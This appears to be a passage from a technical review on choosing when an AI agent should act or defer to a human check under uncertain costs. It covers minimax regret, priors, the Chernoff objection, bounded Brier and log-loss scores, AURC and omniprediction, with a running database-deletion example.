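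Horowitz and Lee (2026), in *Binary Classification with the Maximum Score Model and Linear Programming*, also minimise the worst regret and allow the classifier to abstain, but their uncertainty is about the model. They classify people by the sign of a weighted sum of their characteristics, and the data may only confine that sum to an interval. If the whole interval is on one side of zero, the person's class is clear. If the interval includes zero, the classifier should abstain, provided that abstaining has a worst regret no larger than that of assigning either class. If it can't abstain, it should randomise. The database agent's checks cost too much for it to defer throughout its contested zone, so e* splits the zone into a part where the agent acts and a part where it defers.

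### Limiting the worst cost

Computer scientists who studied uncertain costs directly mostly tried to limit the worst cost, and they considered two kinds of error without deferral. In *Minimax Classifier for Uncertain Costs*, Wang and Tang (2012) start from a list of possible cost pairs, perhaps from experts who disagree, and look for the classifier with the lowest maximum total cost over the list.

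The method first discards any pair of costs if another pair on the list is at least as high on both. If the costs vary independently within ranges, only the pair with both costs at their highest remains. If the database agent can only act or defer, it would then use Chow's rule with a $10,000 error and a $10 check, which gives a threshold of 0.1%. The rest of the method matters only when no pair is highest on both costs, such as when one expert gives a higher error cost and another gives a higher deferral cost.

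Suppose one expert says a missed fraud costs $200 and a false alarm $20, and another says both cost $40. The table shows the total costs of the strict and loose detectors on the 600 accounts used earlier.

| | First expert's costs | Second expert's costs | Higher of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict detector | $11,500 | $3,200 | $11,500 |
| Loose detector | $5,500 | $9,200 | $9,200 |
| Strict for 31% of accounts, loose for the rest | $7,350 | $7,350 | $7,350 |

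The mixture has the lowest worst cost, though it is not the best choice under either expert's costs. Wang and Tang prove that, however many cost pairs are listed, the minimax classifier is either the best one for a single pair or the minimax one for two of them. As the classifier moves from strict to loose along the best available trade-off, the total cost under any one pair falls to a minimum and then rises. The worst cost at each point is given by the highest of these curves, so it is lowest either at the bottom of one curve or where a falling curve crosses a rising one. In the second case, those two curves alone determine the classifier. With 20 cost pairs, a developer would solve 20 problems with one pair each and 190 with two, then pick the classifier whose worst cost across all 20 pairs is lowest.

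The method was tested on ten public datasets, including credit and medical data, using lists of 3, 5, 10 and 20 cost pairs with random costs between 0 and 10. Its total cost on held-out data was significantly lower than that of the best single-pair classifier in 36 of 40 comparisons, and never significantly higher. On a mushroom dataset with 20 cost pairs, its average total cost was 2,040, compared with 4,269 for the best single-pair classifier and 6,114 for training directly on the highest cost over the whole list.

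The comparison with single-pair classifiers is less impressive than it looks, because the method considers all of those classifiers and many more. Direct training probably did poorly because its procedure built up a simple model one step at a time and could get stuck. Wang and Tang give much the same explanations and call their experiments preliminary. The test also doesn't measure regret, so it doesn't show what the owner gives up if the true costs turn out to be low.

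Xu-Ying Liu and Zhi-Hua Zhou worked with ranges of costs instead of lists. In *Learning with Cost Intervals*, Liu (2010) criticizes existing methods for requiring exact costs. In *Towards Cost-Sensitive Learning for Real-World Applications*, Liu and Zhou (2012) suggest that the range could come from natural limits, an expert or a statistical confidence interval. They fix the cost of a false alarm at 1 and let the cost of a miss vary between a minimum and a maximum.

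A fixed classifier that misses anything always costs most when misses are as expensive as possible, so limiting the worst cost means training for the maximum. Liu and Zhou worried that the maximum might be far from the truth. Their method, a support vector machine called CISVM, has two steps:

1. Train the classifier to minimise its cost at the maximum of the range.
2. Among different settings of the training procedure, choose the one with the lowest cost at the midpoint of the range on separate validation data.

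The argument for CISVM's second step is that, when the likelihood of each cost is unknown, the midpoint has the smallest worst-case distortion, because it can't be further from the true cost than half the width of the range. In the paper's experiments, CISVM did significantly better than ordinary cost-sensitive training that used the minimum, midpoint or maximum cost. The method combines the worst cost with a cost in the middle of the range, and it doesn't minimise regret.

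Wang and Tang object to fixing the false alarm cost at 1. If one expert estimates costs of 2 for a false alarm and 10 for a miss, and another estimates 20 and 60, rescaling makes their miss costs 5 and 3. The first expert's estimates then look like the worse case, although the second expert expects both errors to cost far more.

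## Why do different robust criteria give different thresholds?

Limiting the worst cost and limiting the worst regret give different thresholds from the same estimates. The owner of the database agent estimates that a wrong deletion costs $100 to $10,000 and a check costs $2 to $10, so her contested zone runs from 0.02% to 10%. She can justify a threshold at either end by choosing the criterion and unit that lead to it. As before, the figures for this agent follow from the definitions.

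### Five criteria for one agent

As the previous section showed, limiting the worst-case cost gives a threshold of d2/C2, or 0.10%, and minimax regret gives 0.12%.

Two more criteria use a prior, a probability distribution over the unknown costs. If the costs are independent of the error probability, expected cost depends only on their averages, so the threshold is the average deferral cost divided by the average error cost. Under a uniform prior, every amount in a range is equally likely. The averages are the midpoints of the two ranges, so the threshold is 0.12%, the same as under minimax regret. Under a log-uniform prior, equal multiples are equally likely, so an error is as likely to cost $100 to $1,000 as $1,000 to $10,000. Each average is then the width of the range divided by the natural logarithm of the ratio of its top to its bottom. The averages are $4.97 for deferral and $2,150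 for an error, so the threshold is 0.23%.

The last criterion limits the worst-case ratio, which is the cost of a choice divided by the cost of the best choice given the true costs. If acting is the mistake, the ratio is at most eC2/d1, or e/r1. If deferring is the mistake, it is at most d2/(eC1), or r2/e. These bounds are equal when e² = r1 × r2, so the threshold is 0.45%, the geometric mean of r1 and r2.

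The table also shows how each threshold does on the other criteria, taking the worst case over all error probabilities in the contested zone.

| Criterion | Threshold | Highest expected cost | Highest regret | Highest ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case cost | 0.10% | $10.00 | $9.90 | 100 |
| Minimax regret | 0.12% | $11.88 | $9.88 | 84 |
| Expected cost, uniform prior | 0.12% | $11.88 | $9.88 | 84 |
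| Expected cost, log-uniform prior | 0.23% | $23.12 | $21.12 | 43 |
| Worst-case ratio | 0.45% | $44.72 | $42.72 | 22 |

The ratio criterion lets the agent act most often because it heavily penalises waste even when little money is lost. At an error probability of 0.1%, a $10 check might replace an action with an expected cost of 10 cents. The check then costs 100 times as much as acting, although the difference is only $9.90.

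The largest of these five thresholds is 4.5 times the smallest, while the top of the contested zone is 500 times the bottom. The difference between thresholds hardly matters for the 1,000 proposed deletions in five groups, because under every threshold in the table the agent can decide the group at 0.1% and the employee decides the other four. Under worst-case cost, deciding and deferring are equally good for that first group.

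In other problems the criteria differ more. *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (Denœux, 2018) compares five classical criteria on a choice between stocks whose payoffs depend on which of three economic scenarios occurs. The criteria produced five different rankings, and each of the four stocks worth considering ranked first in at least one.

*The Best of Many Robustness Criteria in Decision Making* (Anunrojwong, Balseiro and Besbes, 2024) measures how badly a rule designed for one criterion can do on another. In its main example, a seller sets a price knowing only the average and the maximum that buyers would pay. In the least favourable cases examined, the rule that minimised worst-case regret guaranteed only 45% of the highest revenue the seller could have guaranteed, and 44% of the best achievable ratio. The rule designed for the ratio did well on regret but guaranteed only 68% of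 the highest guaranteed revenue. A compromise rule always reached at least 92% of the best possible result on all three criteria. That guarantee fell to 58% when the seller instead knew only the range of possible values, with its lower end above zero.

The database agent also has a compromise threshold, 0.21%, at which its highest cost, regret and ratio are each at most about 2.1 times the smallest achievable. Each of the three thresholds designed for a single criterion gives 3.8 to 4.5 times the minimum on at least one of the other criteria. The log-uniform prior gives a threshold of 0.23%, close to the compromise, although nobody designed it for that purpose.

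### How much of the unavoidable cost to subtract

*Procurement without Priors* (2025) describes a formula, due to the same three researchers, that covers worst-case performance, regret and the ratio. Adapted to costs, it subtracts λ times the best achievable cost from the cost of a choice and then minimises the worst result. For the agent, this gives the threshold

e = (d2 + λd1)/(C2 + λC1).

Setting λ to 0 subtracts nothing and gives the threshold for worst-case cost. Setting λ to 1 gives the minimax-regret threshold. The ratio threshold comes from the λ at which the smallest achievable worst-case result is zero, about 22.4 here.

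The criteria differ in how they treat costs that the owner could not have avoided. If an error costs $10,000 and a check costs $2, an owner who knew both costs would still pay $2 to check a case with a 1% chance of error. Worst-case cost includes that $2, regret subtracts it from the owner's cost, and the ratio divides the owner's cost by it.

The Hurwicz criterion, one of the five that Denœux compares, scores each option by a weighted average of its worst and best outcomes. The weight on the worst outcome is called the pessimism index, and an index of 1/(1 + λ) gives the threshold above. Minimax regret gives the same threshold as an index of 50%, and the ratio gives the same threshold as an index of about 4%. The ratio therefore puts little weight on the worst outcome, which may surprise an owner who likes it because it sounds cautious.

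### Choosing the unit

The regrets so far have been in dollars. Dividing each regret by the deferral cost measures it in checks. Wrongly acting then loses at most e/r1 − 1 checks, and wrongly deferring loses at most 1 − e/r2. These are equal when e is 2/(1/r1 + 1/r2), the harmonic mean of r1 and r2, which is 0.04%. Dividing by the error cost instead measures regret in errors. The two maximum regrets become e − r1 and r2 − e, which are equal when e is the arithmetic mean, 5%.

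| Criterion | In dollars | In deferral costs | In error costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case cost | 0.10% | 0.02% | 10% |
| Minimax regret | 0.12% | 0.04% | 5% |
| Expected cost, uniform prior | 0.12% | 0.10% | 0.28% |
| Expected cost, log-uniform prior | 0.23% | 0.19% | 1.1% |
| Worst-case ratio | 0.45% | 0.45% | 0.45% |

Changing the unit can move the threshold far more than changing the criterion. The expected-cost thresholds move less than those for worst-case cost and regret, but they still move because dividing by an uncertain cost changes the weight of each possible cost in the average.

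A unit for measuring losses is defensible if it is worth the same to the owner whatever the true costs are. The cost of one deferral is such a unit when staff time is the only resource at stake. Suppose the employee who checks deferred records also repairs wrong deletions, a check takes five minutes, and a repair takes between 50 minutes and about 417 hours. The owner can measure every loss in checks without knowing what an hour of staff time is worth in dollars, and the minimax-regret threshold is 0.04%.

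Error costs meet the test when every error does the same harm, such as an injury, and the owner is unsure how much staff time is worth spending to prevent one. If she thinks a check could be worth anything from 0.02% to 10% of an injury, minimax regret gives a threshold of 5%, which would let through a case with a 4% chance of injuring someone. If she finds this unacceptable, she probably doesn't believe a check could be worth a tenth of an injury, and should lower the top of her range.

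Neither unit suits the database agent, because both of its costs are uncertain in dollars. Suppose a deletion has a 1% chance of being wrong. If an error costs $10,000 and a check costs $2, acting wastes $98 on average, which is 0.0098 of the cost of an error. If an error costs $100 and a check costs $10, deferring wastes only $9 on average, but that is 0.09 of the cost of an error. Measured in errors, deferring looks nine times as bad, so the agent would risk losing $98 to avoid losing $9. The problem is smaller when the owner knows one of the two costs exactly, because measuring in dollars and measuring in that cost give the same threshold.

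The worst-case ratio has no unit, which helps when the owner can't say which cost is stable. But it depends on which costs she includes. If she adds $5 of running costs to every case, whether the agent acts or defers, the ratio threshold falls from 0.45% to 0.15%. The regret threshold stays the same, because regret is the difference between the two options' costs, and a cost common to both cancels.

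Worst-case cost is even more sensitive to costs that the decision can't affect. *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (Anderson and Zachary, 2022) gives this as a reason why planners of energy networks and flood defences prefer regret. Suppose that errors are cheap and checks expensive only during an outage, which costs the company $50,000 whatever the agent does. The outage is then always the worst case, so only the costs during it count, and the worst-case-cost threshold rises from 0.10% to 10%.

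Anderson and Zachary also simulated random problems with three options and two equally likely scenarios, where all costs were between 0 and 1. Minimising the worst cost gave an average cost of 0.343, and minimising the worst regret gave 0.329. A planner who knew the scenarios were equally likely could have achieved 0.325, so minimising the worst regret came within about 1% of the best possible average. The test is small and artificial, but it suggests that minimising the worst regret often sacrifices less average performance than minimising the worst cost.

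### An option that nobody chooses

Herman Chernoff raised the best-known objection to minimax regret in 1954. Adding an option can change the choice between the existing options, even if nobody chooses the new one. Suppose the database agent is considering a deletion that has a 0.1% chance of being an error, and it can either go ahead or ask for a check. Only two combinations of costs are possible. In the expensive-error state, an error costs $10,000 and a check costs $2. In the cheap-error state, an error costs $100 and a check costs $10. A third option might be an outside reviewer who charges $15 in the cheap-error state and whose fee an insurer covers in the expensive-error state.

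| Option | Expected cost, expensive-error state | Expected cost, cheap-error state | Highest regret without the reviewer | Highest regret with the reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act | $10.00 | $0.10 | $8.00 | $10.00 |
| Defer to the employee | $2.00 | $10.00 | $9.90 | $9.90 |
| Use the reviewer | $0.00 | $15.00 | | $14.90 |

Without the reviewer, acting has the smaller worst regret. Adding the reviewer lowers the best achievable cost in the expensive-error state from $2 to $0, which adds $2 to the regret of acting in that state. The threshold between acting and deferring to the employee drops from 0.12% to just under 0.10%, so the agent now defers, although nothing about either option has changed.

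Chernoff thought a reasonable criterion would satisfy the independence of irrelevant alternatives, meaning that an unchosen option should not affect the choice among the others. Worst-case cost and expected cost satisfy it because they score each option separately. *Choice Structures in Games* (2023) notes that regret minimisation cannot be expressed as a single ranking of options, so its recommendations have to be specified separately for each set of options.

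Pairwise comparisons can form a cycle, as Anderson and Zachary point out. Suppose that across three states A costs $1, $2 and $3, B costs $2, $3 and $1, and C costs $3, $1 and $2. A can cost $2 more than B, while B can cost at most $1 more than A, so B is better. By the same reasoning, C is better than B and A is better than C.

The objection matters in practice when other people supply the options. Anderson and Zachary warn that a firm competing for a public contract could gain an advantage by submitting a second project that it expects to lose, because the extra project increases the regret of choosing a rival.

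Manski (2019), in *Econometrics For Decision Making*, defends minimax regret by citing Amartya Sen's argument that satisfying such an axiom is not in itself a good reason to adopt a criterion, because the context of the decision matters. He also argues that a violation matters only if it reduces welfare. When minimax regret picks a single option, no other option is at least as good in every state and better in some, so Chernoff's examples never show it choosing a plainly inferior one.

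A more technical reply limits which options can cause a reversal. *Maximin Safety* (2015) gives an axiom, satisfied by minimax regret, under which adding an option that is not strictly best in any state cannot change the choice among the others. A contractor who always charges more than the employee therefore has no effect on the agent's choice, but the reviewer does, because the reviewer is the cheapest option in the expensive-error state. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) still uses a version of this axiom in its account of minimax regret. The restriction makes manipulation harder, but a bidder can still manipulate the choice by promising excellent results in an unlikely scenario.

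Stoye (2011), in *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences*, treats violations of independence as the behavioural sign that a person perceives ambiguity, which is uncertainty they can't attach probabilities to. On this view, the reversal is part of what it means to lack a prior. This explains the reversal but doesn't justify it to someone who thinks everyone should have a prior.

The objection has little force for an agent that can only act or defer, because its set of options never changes. It matters when a developer adds an option, such as refusing the task or making a backup first. The owner should then recalculate the threshold between acting and deferring, even if the agent rarely uses the new option.

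### Should the owner commit to a prior?

The main argument for a prior comes from Leonard Savage, who proved in 1954 that anyone whose choices satisfy certain axioms acts as if they were maximising expected utility under some subjective probabilities. Anderson and Zachary conclude that any rule that does not imply probabilities will sometimes violate an axiom that seems reasonable for rational decisions.

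A second argument is that avoiding a prior does not avoid arbitrary judgements. Anderson and Zachary observe that minimax rules often replace arbitrary probabilities with an equally arbitrary choice of a few scenarios. When a decision sets n continuous quantities, at most n + 1 scenarios determine the answer, so at most two determine a single threshold. The database agent's threshold of 0.12% depends entirely on the expensive-error and cheap-error states, and the owner would get the same threshold by giving each state a 50% chance. If she would not be comfortable defending those odds, she may not want to use the threshold.

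Abraham Wald, who founded statistical decision theory, gave the basic case against relying on a prior. In 1950 he recommended minimising the worst expected loss when a prior "does not exist or is unknown to the experimenter". Manski adds that Bayesians have long struggled to say how people should choose priors and have not agreed on a default for people who lack one. The agent's owner faces this difficulty because uniform and log-uniform priors both look neutral, but one gives a threshold nearly twice as high as the other.

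Listing scenarios and treating them as equally likely doesn't settle the threshold, because the result depends on how the scenarios are divided. In Denœux's stock example, splitting one scenario according to whether there is life on Mars changes the best investment, since that scenario now counts twice. Similarly, if the agent's owner lists a $100 error and a $10,000 error as equally likely and assumes a check costs $6 on average, the threshold is 0.12%. If she splits the expensive error into "the customer complains" and "the customer sues", each costing $10,000, the threshold falls to 0.09%.

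Savage also criticized Wald's alternative, the worst-case criterion. In 1951 he called it "ultrapessimistic" and pointed out that it could lead people to ignore any amount of relevant evidence. The database agent is a mild example. If the owner learned that a wrong deletion costs at least $5,000, the contested zone would shrink from 0.02%–10% to 0.02%–0.2%, but the worst-case-cost threshold would remain 0.10%. The minimax-regret threshold would fall to 0.08%. Manski prefers regret partly for this reason. With data from a balanced medical trial, minimax regret roughly amounts to choosing the treatment that did better, while the worst-case criterion ignores the trial.

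Axioms do not settle which criterion to use, because different sets of axioms imply different criteria. Anderson and Zachary describe eight axioms from Stoye that together imply minimax regret. Denœux describes Kenneth Arrow and Leonid Hurwicz's result that four other axioms, with some technical conditions, imply that only the best and worst outcome of each option should matter. Nordbrock (1974), in *A Rational Decision Criterion, the Iterated Minimax Regret Criterion*, lists eight desirable properties and shows that no common criterion has all of them. A repeated version of minimax regret has all eight, but only for some problems.

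Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, concludes that expected welfare, worst-case welfare and minimax regret are all reasonable, and that nobody can call a choice optimal when each option is better in some state. He would use a prior when the decision maker finds it credible. This seems right for the agent's owner too, since a prior based on past incidents deserves more trust than one chosen to make the calculation possible.

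The owner may also know something about the probabilities without having a full prior. Researchers often represent such knowledge as a set of probability distributions. *Regret-Based Budgeted Decision Rules Under Severe Uncertainty* (Nakharutai, Destercke and Troffaes, 2024) discusses a rule that discards an option only if another has a higher expected value under every distribution in the set. If the set includes every distribution over the owner's cost ranges, the rule discards neither acting nor deferring anywhere in the contested zone, so it doesn't determine what the agent should do there. Nakharutai and colleagues prove that the rule never discards the single option with the smallest worst-case expected regret, so the owner can use regret to choose without contradicting what she knows.

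Anderson and Zachary suggest adding any limits on the probabilities that the planner can defend, for example that an extreme scenario is less likely than a central one. Suppose the database owner considers only the expensive-error and cheap-error states, and is confident only that the expensive-error state has a probability of at most one in five. The worst expected regret of acting then falls to a fifth of its previous value, while that of deferring is unchanged. Setting 0.2 × (10,000e − 2) equal to 10 − 100e raises the threshold from 0.12% to 0.50%. This limit changes the threshold about as much as switching from worst-case cost to the worst-case ratio.

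## Can a system be scored or trained for a whole range of costs?

The criteria in the last section pick a threshold for one owner. A developer who supplies the same agent to many owners has to choose or train a model before any owner has specified a cost. The developer could average each model's results over many cost ratios, which the Brier score, a common measure of the quality of probability estimates, already does.

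### The Brier score is an average over costs

Suppose a system scores 1 − t for a right answer, −t for a wrong one and 0 for deferring. Compared with a right answer, an error loses 1 point and a deferral loses 1 − t, so the cost ratio r is 1 − t. If the system's answer is right with probability p, answering scores p − t on average, so the system should answer when p exceeds t.

Now let t take every value from 0 to 1 with equal weight, and let the system answer whenever its stated confidence p is above t. It earns something only for values of t below p:

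- A right answer earns 1 − t at each of these values, which adds up to p − p²/2.
- A wrong answer earns −t at each of them, which adds up to −p²/2.

With y = 1 for a right answer and y = 0 for a wrong one, both results equal

(y − (y − p)²)/2.

A right answer given with 90% confidence therefore earns 0.495, and a wrong one loses 0.405. The Brier score is the average of (y − p)², so the average earnings are (accuracy − Brier score)/2. If the system had confidence 1 in every right answer and 0 in every wrong one, it would earn y/2 per case, so its imperfect confidence lowers its average earnings by half the Brier score.

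The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the true probability. Every proper scoring rule for yes-or-no outcomes is a weighted average over thresholds, and the rules differ only in their weights. The Brier score gives every cost ratio the same weight, including ratios that no owner would consider.

### Averaging over the plausible range

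If t lies between a and b, confidences below a all lead to deferral and those above b all lead to an answer. The developer can therefore clip p, replacing anything below a with a and anything above b with b. Repeating the calculation with the clipped value p′ gives average earnings of

((y − a)² − (y − p′)²) / (2(b − a)).

Restricting the range of costs can reverse a comparison between two agents. Take the 1,000 proposed deletions in five equal groups, with error probabilities of 0.1%, 0.5%, 2%, 5% and 20%. Agent A gives the two riskiest groups their correct probabilities but can't tell the three safest apart, so it gives all three their average, 0.87%. Agent B gives the three safest groups their correct probabilities but gives both of the riskiest their average, 12.5%. Both agents are calibrated. Suppose a check costs $5 and an error costs between $100 and $5,000, so the cost ratio is between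 0.1% and 5%.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.0467 | 0.0489 |
| Average shortfall within the range, as a share of an error's cost | 1.36% | 1.32% |
| Cost per deletion if an error costs $1,000 | $5.00 | $4.20 |

Agent B's total cost is no higher than agent A's at any error cost in the range, but A has the better Brier score. A scores better because it distinguishes a 5% risk from a 20% risk, even though every owner in this range can defer both.

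Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) derive this bounded-threshold Brier score in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, for decisions such as whether to treat a patient. They assume treatment costs the same whether or not the patient is ill, just as a check costs d whether or not the agent was right. They also hold the cost of a missed illness fixed, so their score measures every loss in units of that cost. Their main theorem omits a factor of 2 that appears in the proof, but this doesn't affect rankings.

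They do the same for log loss, which charges minus the logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened. Log loss weights the shortfall at each cost ratio by 1/(r(1 − r)), which spreads the weight evenly over the logarithm of the odds. The bounded version subtracts the log loss of the clipped outcomes from that of the clipped predictions and divides by the width of the range in log-odds. For the database agent, whose cost ratio is between 0.02% and 10%, the two scores distribute their weight very differently:

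| Cost ratio | Weight in the bounded Brier score | Weight in the bounded log loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02% to 0.1% | 1% | 25% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 9% | 37% |
| 1% to 10% | 90% | 38% |

When r is small, dividing by r(1 − r) is almost the same as measuring each loss in units of the cost of a check instead of the cost of an error. Log loss is therefore the better choice for an owner who knows roughly what a check costs but not what an error costs. It also gives more weight to rare, expensive errors, though over the full range it still ranks agent A above agent B.

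### Tamoxifen and decision curves

Flores and colleagues had a language model read 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences to see which measures researchers use. Among papers with binary classifiers, 56% at ICML, a machine learning conference, and 61% at FAccT, which covers fairness, reported accuracy. Scoring by accuracy assumes that both kinds of error cost the same. At CHIL, a health conference, 79% reported AUC, the area under the ROC curve. Fewer than 15% of papers used proper scoring rules. These figures are approximate because the team checked only a handful of papers by hand.

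Their main example is tamoxifen, a drug that doctors offer to women at high risk of breast cancer. One guideline sets the threshold at a 1.66% risk, another at 3%, and researchers often cite 2%. Flores and colleagues compared four models on a public dataset. They had modified one of these, built from many small decision trees, to use a 2% threshold during training. Over the full range of costs, the modified model had by far the worst Brier score, 0.0415 against 0.0263 for each of the others. Between 1.66% and 3%, its bounded score was 18% lower (better) than the others'. The ranking held under moderate changes to the bounds but reversed as the range widened towards 0–100%. The result comes from one dataset, and the published table has no margins of error, but it shows that a developer who looked only at the usual scores would have discarded the most useful model.

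Medical researchers had already raised this objection to the Brier score. In 2017 Assel and colleagues argued that the score misleads doctors because it averages over thresholds that no doctor would use. Medical researchers often use decision curve analysis, which plots a model's net benefit at each threshold. Net benefit is the share of all patients who are ill and treated, minus the threshold odds times the share who are healthy and treated. At a threshold of 10%, the odds are 1 to 9, so nine needless treatments cancel out one needed treatment.

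Flores and colleagues reproduced their simulation, in which 20% of patients are ill, and added a bounded score for thresholds between 5% and 20%.

| Test | Brier score | Net benefit at 5% | Net benefit at 20% | Bounded Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly sensitive | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| Well calibrated | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| Highly specific | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
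| Treat everyone | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.20 |
| Treat no one | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.35 |

The ordinary Brier score ranks the highly sensitive test below treating no one, while the bounded score ranks it first, as net benefit does at both thresholds. The bounded score and net benefit agree because net benefit at a threshold c is the share of patients who are ill, minus the shortfall divided by 1 − c. The objection raised by Assel and colleagues therefore holds for the full range, but averaging over a bounded range answers it.

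Averaging net benefit itself gives slightly different results. Net benefit is divided by 1 − c, so its unit changes with the threshold and higher thresholds count for more. For thresholds between 5% and 20%, the extra weight is at most 19%. For an agent with cost ratios well below 1%, it is negligible.

### When the model sets its own costs

Hand showed in 2009 that AUC is also an average over costs. For a calibrated model, this amounts to picking a case at random, using the model's own probability for that case as the cost ratio, and averaging the resulting shortfalls. AUC would put 60% of its weight on a cost ratio of 0.87% for agent A, and none on that ratio for agent B. If the two agents' owners had identical costs, they would have no reason to accept different weights.

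Hand's alternative, the H-measure, uses one distribution of costs for every model, but someone still has to choose its shape. *A better Beta for the H measure of classification performance* (2012) proposes putting the peak at the share of cases in one of the two classes, which makes errors on the rarer class more expensive. About 5.5% of the 1,000 deletions would be wrong, so if a check costs $5, the peak would imply that an error costs $91. If the agent improved until only 1% were wrong, the implied cost would rise to $500, although a wrong deletion would do no more harm than before.

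*Visualization of Tradeoff in Evaluation* (2015) calls the H-measure's assumptions arbitrary and notes that defenders of AUC have justified it under different assumptions. But every average over costs depends on an assumption of this kind. If the owner chooses the range and states the weights, the people who will bear the costs can at least challenge those choices.

### Does the area under the risk-coverage curve have a cost interpretation?

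The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) is a popular summary of a system that can defer (*Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction*, 2026). The curve plots the error rate among decided cases against coverage, the share of cases the system decides. According to Franc and colleagues, AURC is the expected error rate among decided cases when the target coverage is drawn uniformly at random.

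An owner's cost depends on the total number of errors and deferrals, but AURC divides the errors by the number of decided cases and leaves out the deferrals, so it isn't a cost that any owner bears. *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues, 2024) shows that AURC weights each error by −ln(1 − G), where G is the share of cases in which the system was no more confident than in this one. An error at the 99th percentile of confidence therefore counts 6.6 times as much as one at the median. The weights depend only on how the system ranks cases by confidence, not on what errors or deferrals cost.

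Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, argue that AURC gives too much weight to confident errors. They propose AUGRC instead, which averages the share of all cases that the system decides and gets wrong. Replacing AURC with AUGRC changed the ranking of methods on five of the six datasets they tested. AUGRC has a cost interpretation that follows from Hand's result. For a calibrated system, it equals half the square of the error rate plus half the average shortfall, with cost ratios drawn from the system's own error probabilities. AUGRC therefore has the same defect as AUC, because the cost ratios depend on the system being scored.

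The derivation above shows that the Brier score is a score over many thresholds, provided the user sets the threshold from the costs and takes the stated probabilities at face value. Traub and colleagues also say that it technically is not. Their objection that it mixes the quality of the ranking with calibration is stronger, because an owner who can recalibrate the probabilities may care only about the ranking.

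Neither area accounts for some errors costing more than others unless someone supplies those costs. *UtilityBench* (2026) proves that two systems with errors at the same ranks have the same AURC even if one system's errors cost far more, and that AURC can rank two systems in the opposite order to a score that includes costs. For example, suppose two agents each rank four tasks by confidence. The first agent gets its second most confident task wrong, at a cost of $10, and the second agent gets its third most confident task wrong, at a cost of $1,000. Their AURCs are 0.27 and 0.15, so the second agent ranks higher even though its error costs more.

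### Training for several sets of owners

Any weighting over thresholds can also serve as a training target. Sharma (2026), in *Budgeted Proper Loss Design for Uncertain Decision Thresholds*, considers a developer who can describe several kinds of user, each with its own distribution of thresholds, but doesn't know which kind will use the model. The developer spreads a fixed total weight over the thresholds and must give each at least a minimum amount, so that the model still learns reasonable probabilities everywhere.

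A training loss with weight w(t) gives a guarantee of the form

worst user's regret ≤ multiplier × training regret.

Regret here means the excess over what the true probabilities would achieve. The multiplier is the largest ratio, over all thresholds, of any user's density to w(t). Sharma finds the weighting with the smallest multiplier:

1. At each threshold, take the highest of the users' densities.
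2. Divide by a constant, and raise anything below the minimum to the minimum.
3. Choose the constant so that the total weight matches the budget.

Suppose one group's thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 0.5 and another's between 0.75 and 1. The higher of the two groups' densities is 2 on the first interval, 4 on the second and 0 in between. If the weight must be at least 1 everywhere and total 2, the best weights are 1.75 on the first interval, 3.5 on the second and 1 in between. They give a multiplier of 8/7, compared with 4/3 for a weighting based on the average of the two densities and 2 for the Brier score.

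A smaller multiplier does not guarantee a smaller regret, because changing the loss also changes the model that training produces. Sharma tested this on synthetic data with three overlapping groups of users. Each of the 20 runs fitted a simple model to 1,500 examples. The figures are the worst group's regret multiplied by 1,000.

| Training loss | Multiplier | Regret when the model can fit the data | Regret when it can't |
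|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss | no finite total weight | 0.27 | 17.70 |
| Brier score | 1.75 | 0.32 | 16.97 |
| Average density | 1.60 | 0.32 | 16.96 |
| Sharma's weighting | 1.22 | 0.30 | 16.98 |

Sharma's weighting had a multiplier 30% lower than the Brier score's, but about the same regret. Log loss did best in the first setting, though the standard errors, about 0.06 to 0.07, were larger than the gaps between the methods. Sharma says the results show no general advantage. Sharma also says that an AI system helped with the mathematics, drafting and experiments, and makes no claim of independent checking. The theorem is short enough to verify by hand. The experiments give a developer little reason to replace an ordinary loss.

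### One predictor for every owner

A more ambitious goal is to train one predictor that works almost as well for every owner as a rule designed for that owner. *Omnipredictors* (2021) introduced this idea. When an owner supplies a loss function, a simple formula converts each prediction into an action as if the prediction were the true probability, without using the training data again. For a reject rule, the formula compares the predicted error probability with d/C.

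The guarantee is that, for every loss in a given class, the predictor's expected loss is at most a margin ε higher than that of the best rule in a class of competing rules. The true probabilities would meet this guarantee with ε = 0, but the predictor meets it without access to them. *Omnipredictors for Regression and the Approximate Rank of Convex Functions* (2024) gives the example of a loss that depends on a wholesale price, which may be unknown during training and change afterwards. An employee's hourly cost, or the damage from a lost record, is unknown in the same way.

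*Near-Optimal Algorithms for Omniprediction* (2025) explains that the original work on omniprediction covered all convex losses, and that later work replaced its demanding training condition with two weaker ones, calibration and multiaccuracy. Multiaccuracy requires that the prediction errors be uncorrelated with each of the competing rules. The reject rule fits this framework if the agent may defer with some probability q, because its expected loss is then linear in q, and therefore convex.

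The problem is harder when the competitors are probability forecasts that each owner turns into decisions with a threshold. The loss then jumps at the threshold, and *Omniprediction for All Mixable Proper Losses and Beyond* (2026) points out that the jump can be anywhere, so checking a fixed grid of thresholds is generally not enough. *Multigroup Fairness and Omniprediction* (2026) uses the fact that an omnipredictor keeps its guarantee when its predictions move towards the true probabilities, because this only reduces the loss. *Panprediction* (2025) extends omniprediction to many tasks as well as many losses, which would suit an agent whose deletions and bank transfers need separate guarantees.

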